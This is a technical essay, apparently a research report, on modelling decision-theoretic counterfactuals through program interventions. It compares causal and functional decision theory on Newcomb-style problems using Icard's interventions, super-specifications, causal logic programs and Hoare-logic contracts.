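Causality between the steps of a computation is well defined. If we hold a wire at a new value, we can work out what follows by running the remaining gates. A collection of mathematical facts has no such procedure unless a modeller writes equations for it, as in an FDT graph.

MacAskill shows how badly counterfactuals can go wrong without a circuit. He imagines that in the closest world where 6288 + 1048 isn't 7336, mathematics is radically different, and so are the laws of nature that depend on it, leaving a world with no atoms or electrons and nothing of value. With a circuit that adds the two numbers, we can set the adder's output wires to 7337, and only what is downstream of them changes.

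Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* discusses FDT's need for a theory of counterpossibles. If FDT considered only steps in computations, it might not need one, since it is possible for a wire to carry a different value. One could therefore drop causality between logical facts and keep only computational causality.

The cost is that a predictor needn't run the agent's algorithm to know what it returns. Suppose p and q are enormous numbers, and the agent is this program:

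```
def A():
    return "one" if p * q == q * p else "two"
```

The predictor reads the program, remembers that multiplication gives the same result in either order, and fills the box. She never multiplies p by q, and nothing in her reasoning is a copy of the agent's circuit. If we cut the agent's output wire and feed in "two", her prediction stays the same, so two-boxing looks $1,000 better. An agent that searches for proofs doesn't have this problem, because it is provable in arithmetic that her prediction agrees with A(), however she reached it.

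Other predictors know even less about the algorithm. MacAskill imagines one who goes by nationality, because Scots tend to take one box and the English two. He thinks most ways of predicting people are like this, and that FDT would recommend taking two boxes in such cases, which undermines much of the case for the theory. Demski replies that it isn't clear one should take one box against such weak methods, and that there might also be some logical connection between the agent's choice and the Scots' choices. Perhaps 10% of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that also explains the agent's choice. If the agent had chosen differently, those Scots would have too, though this might not be enough to change the prediction.

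MacAskill also objects that FDT's advice would change abruptly. One could start with a simple physical process that is merely correlated with the agent's choice and gradually make it more like a predictor. At some point, a tiny change would switch FDT's recommendation from taking two boxes to taking one. Demski answers that any theory that picks the best option switches abruptly when two options are nearly equal.

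An agent who is unsure whether the prediction depends on her output can assign a probability c to that dependence. Suppose the prediction is always right if it does depend on her output. One-boxing then gains her $1,000,000c on average through its effect on the prediction, and costs her $1,000, so she should take one box whenever c is above 0.1%. The value of each option changes gradually with c, but her choice switches abruptly at that threshold. This doesn't answer MacAskill's argument about the calculators, though. If there is no fact about which algorithm a device runs, it is unclear what c is the probability of.

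Computational causality can handle some predictors who prove theorems. If the predictor copied the program from the agent's memory, both the predictor's proof and the agent's act depend on what that memory held. The agent can suppose that it held a different program, which changes both the prediction and the act. This is much like the version of Newcomb's problem in which the variable is the circuitry that the predictor scanned. This approach doesn't work for a predictor who wrote the same program independently and proved the same theorem about it.

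## Interventions on running programs

A running program can repeat a line, skip it, or call the same function from several places, whereas a circuit's wiring stays the same for every input. Anyone who intervenes on a program therefore has to decide which part of the run to change and for how long.

### Causal models as short programs

For a program without loops, Pearl's method already gives an answer. Koppel and Jackson (2020), in *Demystifying Dependence*, describe a structural causal model as a deterministic program with random inputs. With the equations listed in causal order, a computer can run them from top to bottom. Koppel illustrates this with a lawn and a sprinkler:

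```
rain      = coin_flip()
sprinkler = not rain
wet_grass = rain or sprinkler
```

Without an intervention, this program always ends with wet grass. An intervention replaces one of the assignments. To keep the sprinkler off, we change the middle line to `sprinkler = False`. The grass is then wet only if it rains, which has probability 1/2.

Now suppose somebody sees the sprinkler running and wonders whether the grass would be wet if it had stayed off. The intervention alone doesn't answer this, because it ignores what she saw. A longer program takes account of both:

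```
rain              = coin_flip()
sprinkler_actual  = not rain
wet_actual        = rain or sprinkler_actual
sprinkler_altered = False
wet_altered       = rain or sprinkler_altered
```

This is a twin network, a model that contains an actual and an altered copy of a system, both with the same background inputs. One runs it many times and keeps only the runs in which the sprinkler in the actual copy is on. It isn't raining in any of those runs, so the grass in the altered copy is always dry, and the probability that it would be wet is 0, not 1/2.

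In Newcomb's problem with the 99% predictor, the shared input is whether the predictor is right. A two-boxer who finds the opaque box empty can infer that the predictor was right. Because this input is unchanged in the altered copy, where her algorithm returns "one", the predictor is right there too, and the box is certain to be full rather than 99% likely to be.

### Holding a variable fixed throughout a run

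Icard, in *From Programs to Causal Models*, extends interventions to every program that a Turing machine can run. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, and Icard uses the tape to store the values of the program's variables. An intervention picks some of the variables and a value for each, and turns the program into a new one that differs in two ways:

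1. It begins by writing the chosen values on the tape.
2. Before every instruction, it checks whether the machine is at a cell that belongs to a chosen variable. If so, it carries out the instruction but leaves the cell's value alone.

The chosen variables therefore keep their values for the whole run, even when the program's instructions would overwrite them. One finds the effect of the intervention by running the program, rather than by looking for a solution as with Pearl's equations.

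One of Icard's stories illustrates the difference. If Alf were in trouble, his neighbours Bea and Cam would each look to see whether the other was already on the way to help. A neighbour who saw that the other wasn't would get ready and set off without looking again. A is 1 if Alf is in trouble, B and C are 1 if Bea and Cam go, and D and E are 1 if Bea and Cam intend to go. All five variables start at 0.

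```
if A = 1 and C = 0:  D := 1
if A = 1 and B = 0:  E := 1
B := D
C := E
```

| Line of the program | Holding A at 1 | Holding A and B at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bea looks for Cam | D becomes 1 | D becomes 1 |
| Cam looks for Bea | E becomes 1 | E stays 0 |
| B := D | B becomes 1 | B stays 1 |
| C := E | C becomes 1 | C stays 0 |

If Alf were in trouble, his neighbours Bea and Cam would both go. But if Alf were in trouble and Bea were going, Cam would stay at home. Pearl's composition axiom rules out this combination, because making Bea go when she would have gone anyway should change nothing else. Icard observes that no earlier account of counterfactuals, including Lewis's, allows both statements.

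Reversibility fails here too, although Icard doesn't discuss it. With A at 1, holding B at 1 makes C equal 0, and holding C at 0 makes B equal 1. Reversibility would then imply that C is 0 when only A is set, but C is 1. Of the three axioms, only effectiveness holds, because the program can't overwrite a variable that is held fixed.

This would matter to Bea if she used such interventions to decide. Suppose Alf is in trouble and she is in fact going to help. If she evaluates helping by holding B at 1, she wrongly concludes that Cam will stay at home. Her mistake is about the act she actually takes, so these interventions violate even the consistency rule.

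The trouble arises because B records two facts: whether Bea is already on her way when Cam looks, and whether she goes in the end. If we call these B0 and B1, holding B1 at 1 changes nothing, as composition requires, and holding B0 at 1 keeps Cam at home. Icard accepts that making the timing explicit would preserve the usual rules but prefers not to do so, because sentences like "if Bea were going to help" leave the timing out. He reports that counterfactuals about programs have their own complete set of axioms, which lacks several rules that Pearl's and Lewis's accounts share.

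In a program with a loop, explicit timing requires a new variable for each pass. In Icard's example, a tortoise starts one step ahead of a hare and moves one step per tick. At each tick the hare has a 1/4 chance of jumping between one and seven steps, and the race ends when it catches up. We can't know in advance how many variables a run will use, but we can still ask counterfactual questions about it. Suppose the hare jumps one step at the first tick, rests at the second, and jumps three at the third, catching the tortoise at position 4. If it hadn't moved at the first tick, the same later jumps would have left it at position 3. It would then have needed a jump of at least two steps to catch up at the fourth tick, which has probability 1/4 × 6/7 = 3/14.

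### Which variables a program makes depend on which

Icard also defines a causal graph for any program. X is a direct cause of Y if, with every other variable held fixed, some change in X changes Y's final value. In the story about Alf, the arrows form a cycle from B to E to C to D and back to B.

A computer can't always work out this graph, even from the full text of the program. It can find any arrow from X to Y that exists by trying pairs of interventions until Y differs, but if there is no arrow, the search may never end. Icard proves that no other method works in every case either. For any program P, we can build another that runs P on the value of X and writes the result to Y. The new program has an arrow from X to Y exactly when P doesn't always give the same result, and no general procedure can determine whether that is so. Direct causation between program variables is therefore only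 semi-decidable, meaning that a computer can confirm every arrow that exists but can't always confirm that an arrow is missing.

Icard also proves that every computably enumerable graph is the causal graph of some program, so programs can have almost any causal structure one could describe. A graph is computably enumerable if some program can list its arrows one by one, even if the list never ends. The proof uses a program that looks for two variables with non-zero values, searches the list for the arrow between them, and copies one value to the other if it finds the arrow. If the arrow isn't on the list, the program searches forever and copies nothing.

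Unlike FDT, this approach doesn't need anyone to draw the dependency graph if the agent has the source code of its whole environment. But the agent may be unable to prove that something does not depend on its output. The graph also includes only the program's variables, so it leaves out any logical fact that the program doesn't compute.

Not all arrows of this kind stand for causes in the ordinary sense. Icard imagines an exam at which students usually forget their pencils. A student is prepared if she brought a pencil or if there are enough spare ones for everybody who needs one. All the students turn out to be prepared. With five more students, everyone would still have been prepared if somebody makes sure that there are as many spare pencils as students, but probably not if there just happened to be enough. The program has a variable for the number of students and another for whether anybody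 matches the number of pencils to it. Changing the number of students changes how many further variables the run contains, but Icard doesn't consider this causing them in any ordinary sense. His framework blurs such distinctions, and he thinks it isn't obvious that people's minds separate causal from logical dependence in any basic way. In his framework, "if the vase had been turquoise, it would have been blue" works the same way as "if the vase had dropped, it would have broken". This suits logical decision theorists, who want one method for both kinds of dependence.

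### Editing one call or the shared definition

Here is the Newcomb program again, with a definition for the agent and a name for the result of each call. The edits below are this report's own illustrations, not examples from Icard or Koppel.

```
def agent():
    return "two"

def newcomb():
    prediction = agent()
    opaque = 1000000 if prediction == "one" else 0
    action = agent()
    return opaque if action == "one" else opaque + 1000
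```

This agent takes both boxes and gets $1,000. To find out what it would get by taking one, we can overwrite the result of the second call or replace the definition of agent():

| Edit | "one" | "two" |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite the second result | $0 | $1,000 |
| Replace the definition | $1,000,000 | $1,000 |

Overwriting the result of the second call reproduces causal decision theory, and replacing the function's definition reproduces FDT. Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to imagining a different algorithm doesn't apply to replacing the definition, because the predictor's call then returns the new value too.

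The five-and-ten problem has only one call, so the two edits give the same results, $5 for "five" and $10 for "ten". Cutting the output wire of a circuit also gives these results.

An agent can even choose by replacing its own definition:

```
def agent():
    return the act a for which newcomb() pays most
           when "return a" replaces the body of agent()
```

This agent runs two edited programs. Each finishes at once because the call to agent() now returns a constant. The agent then picks "one". An agent that overwrote only the second result would never finish. To work out what newcomb() pays, it would have to run the predictor's call. That call runs the agent itself, which would then run the predictor's call again. A causal decision theorist avoids this regress only because she can see that two-boxing pays $1,000 more whatever the prediction is.

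Icard's interventions can resemble either edit, depending on how the program's variables are named. If the programmer calls both results x instead of prediction and action, holding x at "one" throughout the run gives $1,000,000, and holding it at "two" gives $1,000. With separate names, one can hold only the action fixed and get the causal theorist's figures. The two versions behave identically without intervention, so a programmer might easily turn one into the other without thinking that this changed the decision problem. Composition still holds here, since x takes the same value both times.

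When two lines of a program call the same function, the things they describe wouldn't always change together. *Writing Causal Models Like We Write Programs* models an electronic circuit whose more complicated parts are made of many NAND gates, which output 0 only if both inputs are 1. The model describes a noisy NAND gate once and reuses that description for every gate. Although it is written like a program, the model is a causal graph with many copies of one small submodel. A technician who replaces a single gate with a faulty one changes one copy, and the other gates work as before. If an engineer instead changes the design before the factory makes any gates, the shared description changes, and so does every gate. An FDT agent treats its choice as a change to the shared description, like the engineer's.

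### Predictors who don't call the function

Replacing the definition worked because the predictor called agent() by name. Suppose instead that she wrote her own version, which always gives the same answer:

```
def forecast():
    return "two" if 1 + 1 == 2 else "one"
```

If the prediction comes from forecast(), changing agent() doesn't affect it. The agent seems to get $0 by taking one box and $1,000 by taking both, just as if we had overwritten only the second result. We could change forecast() as well, but first we have to know that the two functions should change together. Running them shows only that their outputs match on this occasion, which could be a coincidence, like two calculators both being pink.

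A predictor might also read the agent's source code and work out what it returns. The result then depends on how we replace the definition. We could rewrite the text of the function, or we could leave the text alone and have the computer substitute another value whenever the function returns. For the two-boxing agent, the payoffs for "one" and "two" are:

| How the predictor forms her prediction | Overwrite the second result | Substitute what agent() returns | Rewrite the text of agent() |
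|---|---|---|---|
| Calls agent() | $0, $1,000 | $1,000,000, $1,000 | $1,000,000, $1,000 |
| Runs her own version | $0, $1,000 | $0, $1,000 | $0, $1,000 |
| Reads the source code | $0, $1,000 | $0, $1,000 | $1,000,000, $1,000 |

For the predictor who reads the source code, only an edit to that code can change the prediction, and only if she reads the edited version. If she uses a copy she saved last week, editing the code today has no effect on her prediction.

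Rewriting can also change too much. The new function is a single line that returns a constant, whereas the real agent might have thousands of lines. Imagine a predictor who fills the box if she expects one-boxing, but never does so for a program shorter than ten lines. A long program that takes one box gets the million. But if it evaluates one-boxing by replacing itself with a single line, it calculates that one-boxing would yield nothing, so it takes both boxes. The edit was meant to change only what the function returns, but it also changed the function's length, which affects this predictor's decision. Padding the new function with nine useless lines would fix this case, but another predictor might leave the box empty for programs that contain useless lines.

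### Rules about which edits to allow

Koppel and Jackson want to explain what programmers mean when they say that one piece of software depends on another. They start from the old idea that A depends on B if changing B can change A. They consider Icard's interventions too limited because holding a variable fixed for a whole run gives no way to change it only in, for instance, the fifth pass through a loop. They therefore count any transformation of a program as a possible intervention. This makes it hard to specify where in the run a change should happen, because an earlier change may prevent the fifth pass. They say that finding a fully satisfactory way to do this is an unsolved problem.

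Allowing every transformation causes a different problem, since changing almost any part of a program can break any other part. In their debugging example, a tool finds that a program tends to crash when a certain string is longer than 1,000 characters. If one tested whether the length causes the crash by changing only the number that records it, the program would crash for a new reason, because the number would no longer match the text. A sensible test allows only changes that keep the two in agreement.

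Koppel and Jackson call such a restriction a super-specification, or super-spec. It serves the same purpose as the choice of variables and their possible values in a causal model. They argue that a program's text usually does not contain enough information to determine what depends on what, because which changes are reasonable depends partly on the programmer's intentions.

One of their puzzles is close to Newcomb's problem. A robot turns left or right by a majority vote among five controllers. The controllers use different algorithms but somehow always agree, so changing only one never changes the robot's direction. The direction therefore depends on none of the controllers if the rules allow only one to change at a time, but it depends on them jointly if the rules require all five to change together.

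Koppel has suggested that FDT rests mainly on extra constraints of this kind, though he finds Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation incomplete. In Newcomb's problem, the constraint would require the predicted act to equal the actual act. An ordinary causal graph can express this only by using a single node for both, whereas a super-spec can keep them as separate variables and forbid any intervention that makes them differ. The super-spec would therefore also cover forecast(), the predictor's own version of the agent, whose code has nothing in common with agent(). Overwriting the second result with "one" would be allowed only if the prediction changed too, and the payoffs would be $1,000,000 for one-boxing and $1,000 for two-boxing.

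This accurately describes what FDT does, but it does not explain where the constraint comes from. In the toy smoking model, where smoking and cancer always occur together, a super-spec that forbade interventions from separating them would make giving up smoking look like a way to avoid cancer. The constraint also needs adjusting for a predictor who is right only 99% of the time, since her prediction must be able to differ from the act 1% of the time.

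Koppel made the suggestion while discussing counterfactuals with Chris Leong, who has argued that we can understand them only by already using them. Koppel at first saw no need for counterfactuals in Newcomb's problem. An agent settles what kind of agent it is, the predictor fills the box accordingly, and the agent then acts, so one can reason forwards. Leong replied that everybody agrees about what to do if one can commit in advance, and that the interesting question is what to do when one has not had that chance. Koppel conceded that his graph looks the same as a graph for advance commitment, but he still considered it a faithful picture of the usual problem. He thought a paradox arises only if the model has separate nodes for the prediction and the act and lets them take different values.

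Leong's other complaint was that Pearl's interventions are only part of an explanation, because FDT still needs a way to construct the logical counterfactuals it relies on. He also suspected that intervention presupposes the counterfactuals it should explain, since we either intervene or we don't, and whichever we don't do is itself a counterfactual. Koppel answered that a computer can carry out the procedure step by step. That seems right for a program with a given list of allowed edits, but it doesn't help someone work out which edits to allow.

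### Languages with interventions built in

Some programming languages let a programmer write a probabilistic model and then ask what would happen under an intervention, without rewriting the model by hand. In Omega, which Koppel helped to design, the do operator gives the value one variable would have if a different expression defined another. Koppel describes it as building a twin network. Wang, Stein and colleagues, in *Typed Abstractions for Causal Probabilistic Programming*, report that the language, which they call OmegaC, needs an unusual order of evaluation and dynamic scoping to support this operator. Under dynamic scoping, a name refers to the definition in force when the line runs, not the one in force where the programmer wrote the line. Many programmers dislike this because a change in one place can affect code far away, but it helps somebody who wants a new definition of agent()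 to reach every line that calls it.

Wang and colleagues take a different approach, which they distil from another language, ChiRho. The programmer marks the places where interventions are allowed, and each intervention point has a type, such as true-or-false. The model's type lists its intervention points, so users can see what they can change. A value that an intervention affects has one version for the actual world and another for the altered world, while all other values are the same in both.

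Their example is a car that starts exactly when it has fuel (probability 0.8) and a working battery (probability 0.9). The car didn't start this morning, and we want to know whether it would have started if somebody had filled the tank last night. The programmer marks the fuel as an intervention point and sets it to true in the altered world. She then discards every run in which the actual car starts. The battery is the same in both worlds, so the altered car starts exactly when the battery works. Given that the actual car didn't start, the probability that the battery works is (0.9 × 0.2) / (1 − 0.9 × 0.8) = 9/14, or about 64%.

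In Newcomb's problem, marking the act as the only intervention point would give the causal theorist's answer, and marking a result that both the act and the prediction use would give FDT's. A programmer might also be able to attach one intervention point to two pieces of code, such as agent() and forecast(), so that a single instruction changes both. Wang and colleagues don't discuss this. The types would prevent some mistakes, such as setting the agent's act to a number, and would make the programmer's decision visible to others. But unrelated functions can have the same type, so the types can't determine which functions should share an intervention point.

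### Rules that run in one direction

In the languages so far, a line of code computes a value from earlier ones, so its direction is obvious. A logic program consists of rules such as "wet ← rain", which one can read as "if it rains, the road is wet". Read as a classical implication, the rule also works backwards, because a dry road implies that it isn't raining. Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2025), in *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge*, instead read it as "rain causes the road to be wet". They describe a road beside a field, where a sensor turns on a sprinkler when the sky is clear:

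```
rain      ← cloudy
sprinkler ← not cloudy
wet       ← rain
wet       ← sprinkler
dangerous ← wet
```

Anyone who sees the sprinkler running can infer that the sky is clear. To intervene on the sprinkler, one deletes every rule that has "sprinkler" on the left and adds "sprinkler" as a fact. The altered program doesn't determine whether the sky is clear, since switching on a sprinkler doesn't clear the sky.

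The rules for building longer explanations also preserve this direction. One can chain rules together, add premises, and infer anything from a contradiction, but one cannot reverse a rule. Alexander Bochman, whose theory Rückschloß and Weitkämper build on, says the resulting relation has the properties of ordinary implication, except that a statement need not explain itself.

Rückschloß and Weitkämper (2026), in *How Rules Represent Causal Knowledge*, a later paper with the same main title, separate two things that a rule contributes. Its constraint content is the classical implication, which rules out situations where the cause is present and the effect absent. Its explanatory content is what the rule adds by explaining why something is true. Two programs can agree on which situations are possible and still differ in what they explain. The earlier pair of circuits, in which the box depends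 either on the algorithm's output or on the act, gives an example. Here "f_one" means that the agent's algorithm returns "one":

```
version 1:   one_box ← f_one     full ← f_one
version 2:   one_box ← f_one     full ← one_box
```

If every statement without an explanation counts as false, both versions allow the same two situations, one where all three statements are true and one where none is. As with the circuits, only an intervention on the act distinguishes the two versions. An agent that searches for proofs can learn that one-boxing implies a full box, but that implication is true in both versions, so the agent can't use it to work out which one it is in.

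A directed reading also gives the right answer in the five-and-ten problem. The program contains the fact that the agent takes the ten, a rule that taking the ten leads to $10, and a rule that taking the five leads to $5. To suppose that the agent takes the five, we replace the fact that it takes the ten with the fact that it takes the five, and the program then yields $5. In classical logic, it is also true that if the agent takes the five, it gets $1,000,000. But this conditional isn't one of the program's rules, so it can't be used to derive the payoff after the intervention.

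Programs whose rules form a loop need more care. Suppose a fire in either of two neighbouring houses spreads to the other. Pearl's equations have a solution in which both houses burn even though nothing started a fire in either, because each fire counts as the cause of the other. Rückschloß and Weitkämper exclude this solution by requiring every explanation to start from something outside the loop. Stable models, which were already a standard way to interpret rules in logic programming, give the same result.

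That requirement behaves oddly in the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes and a perfect predictor, which Rückschloß and Weitkämper don't consider. Take an agent who takes one box exactly when she sees the million. We can describe her with positive statements about one-boxing and a full box, or about two-boxing and an empty one:

```
full    ← one_box          empty   ← two_box
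one_box ← full             two_box ← empty
```

In the program on the left, nothing outside the loop supports either statement, so both are false. The box is empty and she takes both boxes. In the program on the right, both statements are false for the same reason, so the box is full and she takes one. The two programs describe the same agent and predictor in different vocabulary, but she gets $999,000 more in the one on the right. Pearl's equations have two solutions, which at least makes the problem visible.

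Loops that pass through a "not" can make a program infer causes from effects. Rückschloß and Weitkämper imagine that hot weather lets pests survive, that these pests remain in a field unless the farmer sprays, and that a farmer who isn't ecological sprays if pests remain. If it is hot and the farmer isn't ecological, he sprays exactly when pests remain, but pests remain exactly when he doesn't spray. This is impossible, so the program rules out hot weather for such farmers. They prove that this can't happen in stratified programs, which have no loops through a "not". In such programs, an intervention affects only what is downstream of it.

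In a probabilistic program, an effect can change the probability of its cause without ruling anything out. In an example from Rückschloß and Weitkämper, two children, Martina and Lukas, ring a doorbell. Anna hears it with probability 2/3 and Kilian with probability 3/4, and each answers if the other doesn't. If Anna answers, she gives the children one chocolate bar, which one of them eats. If Kilian answers, they get none.

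A standard method treats all possible outcomes as equally likely given who heard the bell. If both adults did, there are three outcomes, and Anna answers in two of them, since either child might eat the chocolate. Her overall chance of answering is 1/6 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/2. If Martina feels ill and won't eat any, only two outcomes remain when both adults hear the bell, and Anna's chance falls to 1/6 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12. Martina's illness therefore seems to affect who answers the door. Rückschloß and Weitkämper prevent this by working through the program in causal order, settling who answers before considering who eats. Anna's chance is then 5/12 whether or not Martina is ill.

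All of this takes the rules and their direction as given. In *From probability to causality in probabilistic logic programming* (2026), Wurm, Rückschloß and Weitkämper ask when probabilities alone can determine the direction. They find conditions under which any two programs with the same probabilities also give the same results for every intervention. One condition is faithfulness, which deterministic rules, like deterministic gates, often violate. They therefore require every rule in these programs to have a probability strictly between 0 and 1, and recommend keeping deterministic rules in a separate database of background facts. The rule that derives a deterministic agent's act from its algorithm's output has probability 1, so their method doesn't cover the step where causal decision theory and FDT disagree.

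## Hoare logic: assuming an action and assigning it

Running an edited program shows what happens in a single run. To learn what a program does from every starting point, programmers try to prove it, often in a logic that Robert Floyd and Tony Hoare developed in the 1960s. Its statements are Hoare triples, written {P} c {Q}. A triple means that if the precondition P holds before program c runs, and c finishes, then the postcondition Q holds afterwards. For example, {x = 0} x := x + 1 {x = 1} is a valid triple.

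Proofs usually work backwards from the postcondition. If Q is to hold after the assignment x := e, then Q with e in place of x must hold before it. Here is a program for a two-boxer's winnings:

```
total := opaque
total := total + 1000
```

Suppose we want total to be 1,001,000 at the end. Replacing total with total + 1000 gives total + 1000 = 1,001,000, so total must be 1,000,000 after the first line. Replacing total with opaque then gives opaque = 1,000,000. This is the program's weakest precondition, the least demanding condition that guarantees the result.

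Working forwards is harder. The University of Maryland's lecture notes *Floyd Hoare Logic* show why with a program that swaps two variables. The same problem occurs here. The first line makes total = opaque true and the second makes it false, so we can't just keep adding equations to a list. A correct forward rule has to mention earlier values. In this case, total used to equal opaque and is now 1,000 more than it was.

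### Two ways to suppose that the agent takes the ten

Program verifiers often have a second command, assume, which changes no variables. After "assume A = 10", the person writing the proof needs to consider only runs in which A is already 10. Proofs about conditionals work the same way, since anyone reasoning about the branch that runs when x < 20 may use the fact that x < 20. The two commands have different weakest preconditions:

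| Command | Weakest precondition for Q |
|---|---|
| assume A = 10 | A = 10 → Q |
| A := 10 | Q with 10 in place of A |

The applications to decision problems below are this report's own constructions. In the five-and-ten problem, let A be the number of dollars the agent takes. If we know that it takes the $5, the precondition is A = 5. To suppose that the agent takes the $10, the program first either assumes A = 10 or assigns 10 to A. It then pays out with money := A.

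| Working backwards | With assume A = 10 | With A := 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Postcondition | money = 0 | money = 10 |
| Before money := A | A = 0 | A = 10 |
| Before the supposition | A = 10 → A = 0 | 10 = 10 |
| Does A = 5 guarantee this? | Yes, because A is not 10 | Yes, because it is always true |

With assume, we can prove both that taking the $10 yields $0 and that it yields $1,000,000. With the assignment, we can prove only that it yields $10, since a payoff of $0 would require 10 = 0.

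The weakest precondition of assume is the conditional that a proof-searching agent relies on, so it fails in the same way when its antecedent is false. Löb's theorem isn't needed, because the precondition already contains the fact that the agent takes the $5. Assigning 10 to A avoids the contradiction because that fact then describes A's earlier value, 5.

An assignment behaves like a Pearl intervention if it comes after the line that computes the variable and before any line that uses it. It also satisfies the consistency rule, because assigning a variable the value it already has changes nothing. Unlike Icard's interventions, which hold a variable fixed for the whole run, an assignment lasts only until another line overwrites the variable. Putting A := 10 before the line where the agent sets A to 5 therefore has no effect on the payoff.

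Logicians who study causal models distinguish the same two kinds of supposition. *Expressivity Landscape for Logics with Probabilistic Interventionist Counterfactuals* (2023) uses one conditional for learning that something is true and another for making it true by intervening. *Thinking About Causation* (2020) writes an intervention as an assignment inside a formula, so [X = x]γ means that γ holds once X is cut off from its causes and fixed at x.

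### Assigning the act in Newcomb's problem

This is the Newcomb program from before, with 1 for taking one box and 2 for taking both:

```
prediction := agent()
opaque := 1000000 if prediction = 1 else 0
action := agent()
total := opaque if action = 1 else opaque + 1000
```

The weakest precondition for total = t is opaque = t if we insert action := 1 before the last line, and opaque + 1000 = t if we insert action := 2 there instead. Both assignments come after the predictor has filled the box, so opaque is the same either way and two-boxing pays $1,000 more. Assignment alone therefore gives the causal decision theorist's answer.

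If we put "assume action = 1" in the same place, what we can prove depends on what we already know. If we know that agent() returns 2, we can prove any total. If we know only that the two calls return the same value, we can do the evidential decision theorist's calculation, in which action = 1 implies prediction = 1 and a total of $1,000,000, and action = 2 implies a total of $1,000.

### Supposing that the agent meets a contract

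To get the logical decision theorist's answer, we need a supposition that covers both calls, and programmers already have something suitable in the procedure contract. A contract specifies what must be true when other code calls the procedure and what will be true when it returns. In Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier, programmers write these conditions after "requires" and "ensures". One procedure in the University of Maryland notes requires a number of at least 10 and ensures a result of at least 25. A proof about a program that calls this procedure can rely on the contract and ignore the code inside the procedure, called its body. *Causality and Semantic Separation* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) mentions this as a normal part of verification, in which a proof may assume a specification for library functions.

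Suppose, then, that the contract for agent() is that it returns 1. The proof goes line by line:

```
1. prediction = 1       by the contract
2. opaque = 1000000     from 1
3. action = 1           by the contract
4. total = 1000000      from 2 and 3
```

Under the contract that agent() returns 2, the same steps give a total of $1,000. An agent that compares these contracts takes one box. In the five-and-ten problem, the contracts "returns 5" and "returns 10" give $5 and $10.

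The contract has to specify one value. If it requires only that agent() return 1 or 2, we can't rule out a first call that returns 1 and a second that returns 2, for a total of $1,001,000. When the agent has an input, the contract should cover every input. In the version with two transparent boxes, the predictor works out what the agent would do on seeing a full box. If the contract specifies only that the agent then takes both boxes, the predictor leaves the box empty. The total is $0 or $1,000, depending on what the agent does on seeing an empty box, which the contract doesn't specify. So it is natural to suppose a whole policy, as in updateless decision theory.

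If the real agent() returns 2, the first contract is false of the real code, and a verifier that checked the body would reject it. But the proof above contains no contradiction, because it uses only the contract, the four lines of the Newcomb program and some arithmetic, not the body. These are all true together for any procedure that returns 1, and such procedures exist. In effect, the proof shows that every procedure meeting the contract would earn $1,000,000, which is true even if the real agent isn't one of them.

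This differs slightly from replacing the agent's definition with "return 1", which specifies a single procedure. The contract also covers procedures with thousands of lines. Replacing the definition gave a wrong answer for the predictor who never fills the box for a program shorter than ten lines. Under the contract we can't prove any total, because it doesn't specify the program's length, but we could add the real program's length to it.

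Closing the body also blocks the misleading proof in the five-and-ten problem, because the step from "a proof exists" to "the agent takes the five" depends on the agent's code. The effect on Troll Bridge is less satisfying. In the first version, the bridge holds if Peano arithmetic is consistent, which Peano arithmetic can't prove. Under the contract that the agent crosses, Peano arithmetic can't prove either that the bridge blows up or that the agent crosses safely. The agent is no longer certain of an explosion, but it has no definite payoff to compare with the 0 it gets from wading.

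### Predictors who look inside the procedure

This protection fails if the predictor reads the text of agent() and works out what it returns. To prove anything about her prediction, we have to work through the same text, which gives prediction = 2. The contract still gives action = 1, so the total is $0, and the agent seems better off taking both boxes for $1,000. If we also use the fact that the text she read is the text of agent(), we can prove that agent() returns both 1 and 2, and from that contradiction we can prove any total.

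Something similar happens with a predictor who has written her own version of the agent, forecast(). Suppose that both procedures really return 2. By opening both bodies, we can prove two facts: forecast() returns the same value as agent(), and forecast() returns 2. We then close the bodies, keep some of what we have proved, and suppose that agent() returns 1. The result depends on what we kept:

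| What we keep about forecast() | Total if agent() returns 1 |
|---|---|
| It returns the same value as agent() | $1,000,000 |
| It returns 2 | $0 |
| Both facts | Any total is provable |
| Neither fact | Either $0 or $1,000,000 |

Both facts are theorems, and Hoare logic has no rule for preferring one to the other. A logical decision theorist wants to keep the first, but shouldn't keep every theorem of that form. Let moons() be a procedure that returns the number of moons of Mars, which is 2. We can also prove that moons() returns the same value as agent(), and if we keep that fact, supposing that the agent takes one box implies that Mars has only one moon. The modeller therefore has to decide which agreements between procedures to write into the procedures' contracts. Koppel and Jackson's super-specifications record this same decision.

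### Endless loops and fallible predictors

Because a Hoare triple applies only if the program finishes, every triple about a program that runs forever is valid. We can prove that an endless loop leaves the agent with $1,000,000, or with any other sum. Some agents that simulate themselves, such as the one that overwrites only the second call's result, never finish their calculations. An agent that ranked its acts by what it could prove about such a calculation could get any ranking.

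Logicians call this kind of guarantee partial correctness. Total correctness also requires the program to finish (Zilberstein, 2025, *Outcome Logic*). This requirement deals with endless loops but doesn't fix the problem with "assume". For a line that loops forever unless A = 10, the weakest precondition for Q under partial correctness is "A = 10 → Q", the same as for "assume A = 10". Under total correctness, it is "A = 10 and Q". If we know that A is 5, we can prove any claim about taking the $10 under partial correctness and none under total correctness, so neither helps the agent choose.

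Ordinary triples also lack probabilities. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the contract "returns 1" guarantees only that the total is $1,000,000 or $0, and the contract "returns 2" guarantees only that it is $1,000 or $1,001,000. These guarantees don't determine which act is better.

Zilberstein discusses a similar weakness in the search for software bugs. Suppose a program sometimes crashes. The best available triple has the postcondition "it worked or it crashed", but this triple is also valid for a program that never crashes, so it doesn't show that the bug is real. Outcome Logic attaches a weight to each outcome. If a program sets x to 0 with probability p and to 1 otherwise, a triple can give these outcomes the weights p and 1 − p. If we apply this logic to Newcomb's problem, the contract "returns 1" gives $1,000,000 with weight 0.99 and $0 with weight 0.01, so one-boxing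 is worth $990,000 on average, compared with $11,000 for two-boxing.

### Comparing two runs

Even with weights, a triple describes one program from one starting point at a time. The causal argument for two-boxing is a comparison: whatever is in the opaque box, taking both pays $1,000 more than taking one. Relational Hoare logic extends triples to pairs of runs, with preconditions and postconditions that can mention variables from both. Call the runs left and right. The causal decision theorist's claim is:

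```
before:  opaque is the same in both runs
left:    action := 1, then compute total
right:   action := 2, then compute total
after:   total on the right = total on the left + 1000
```

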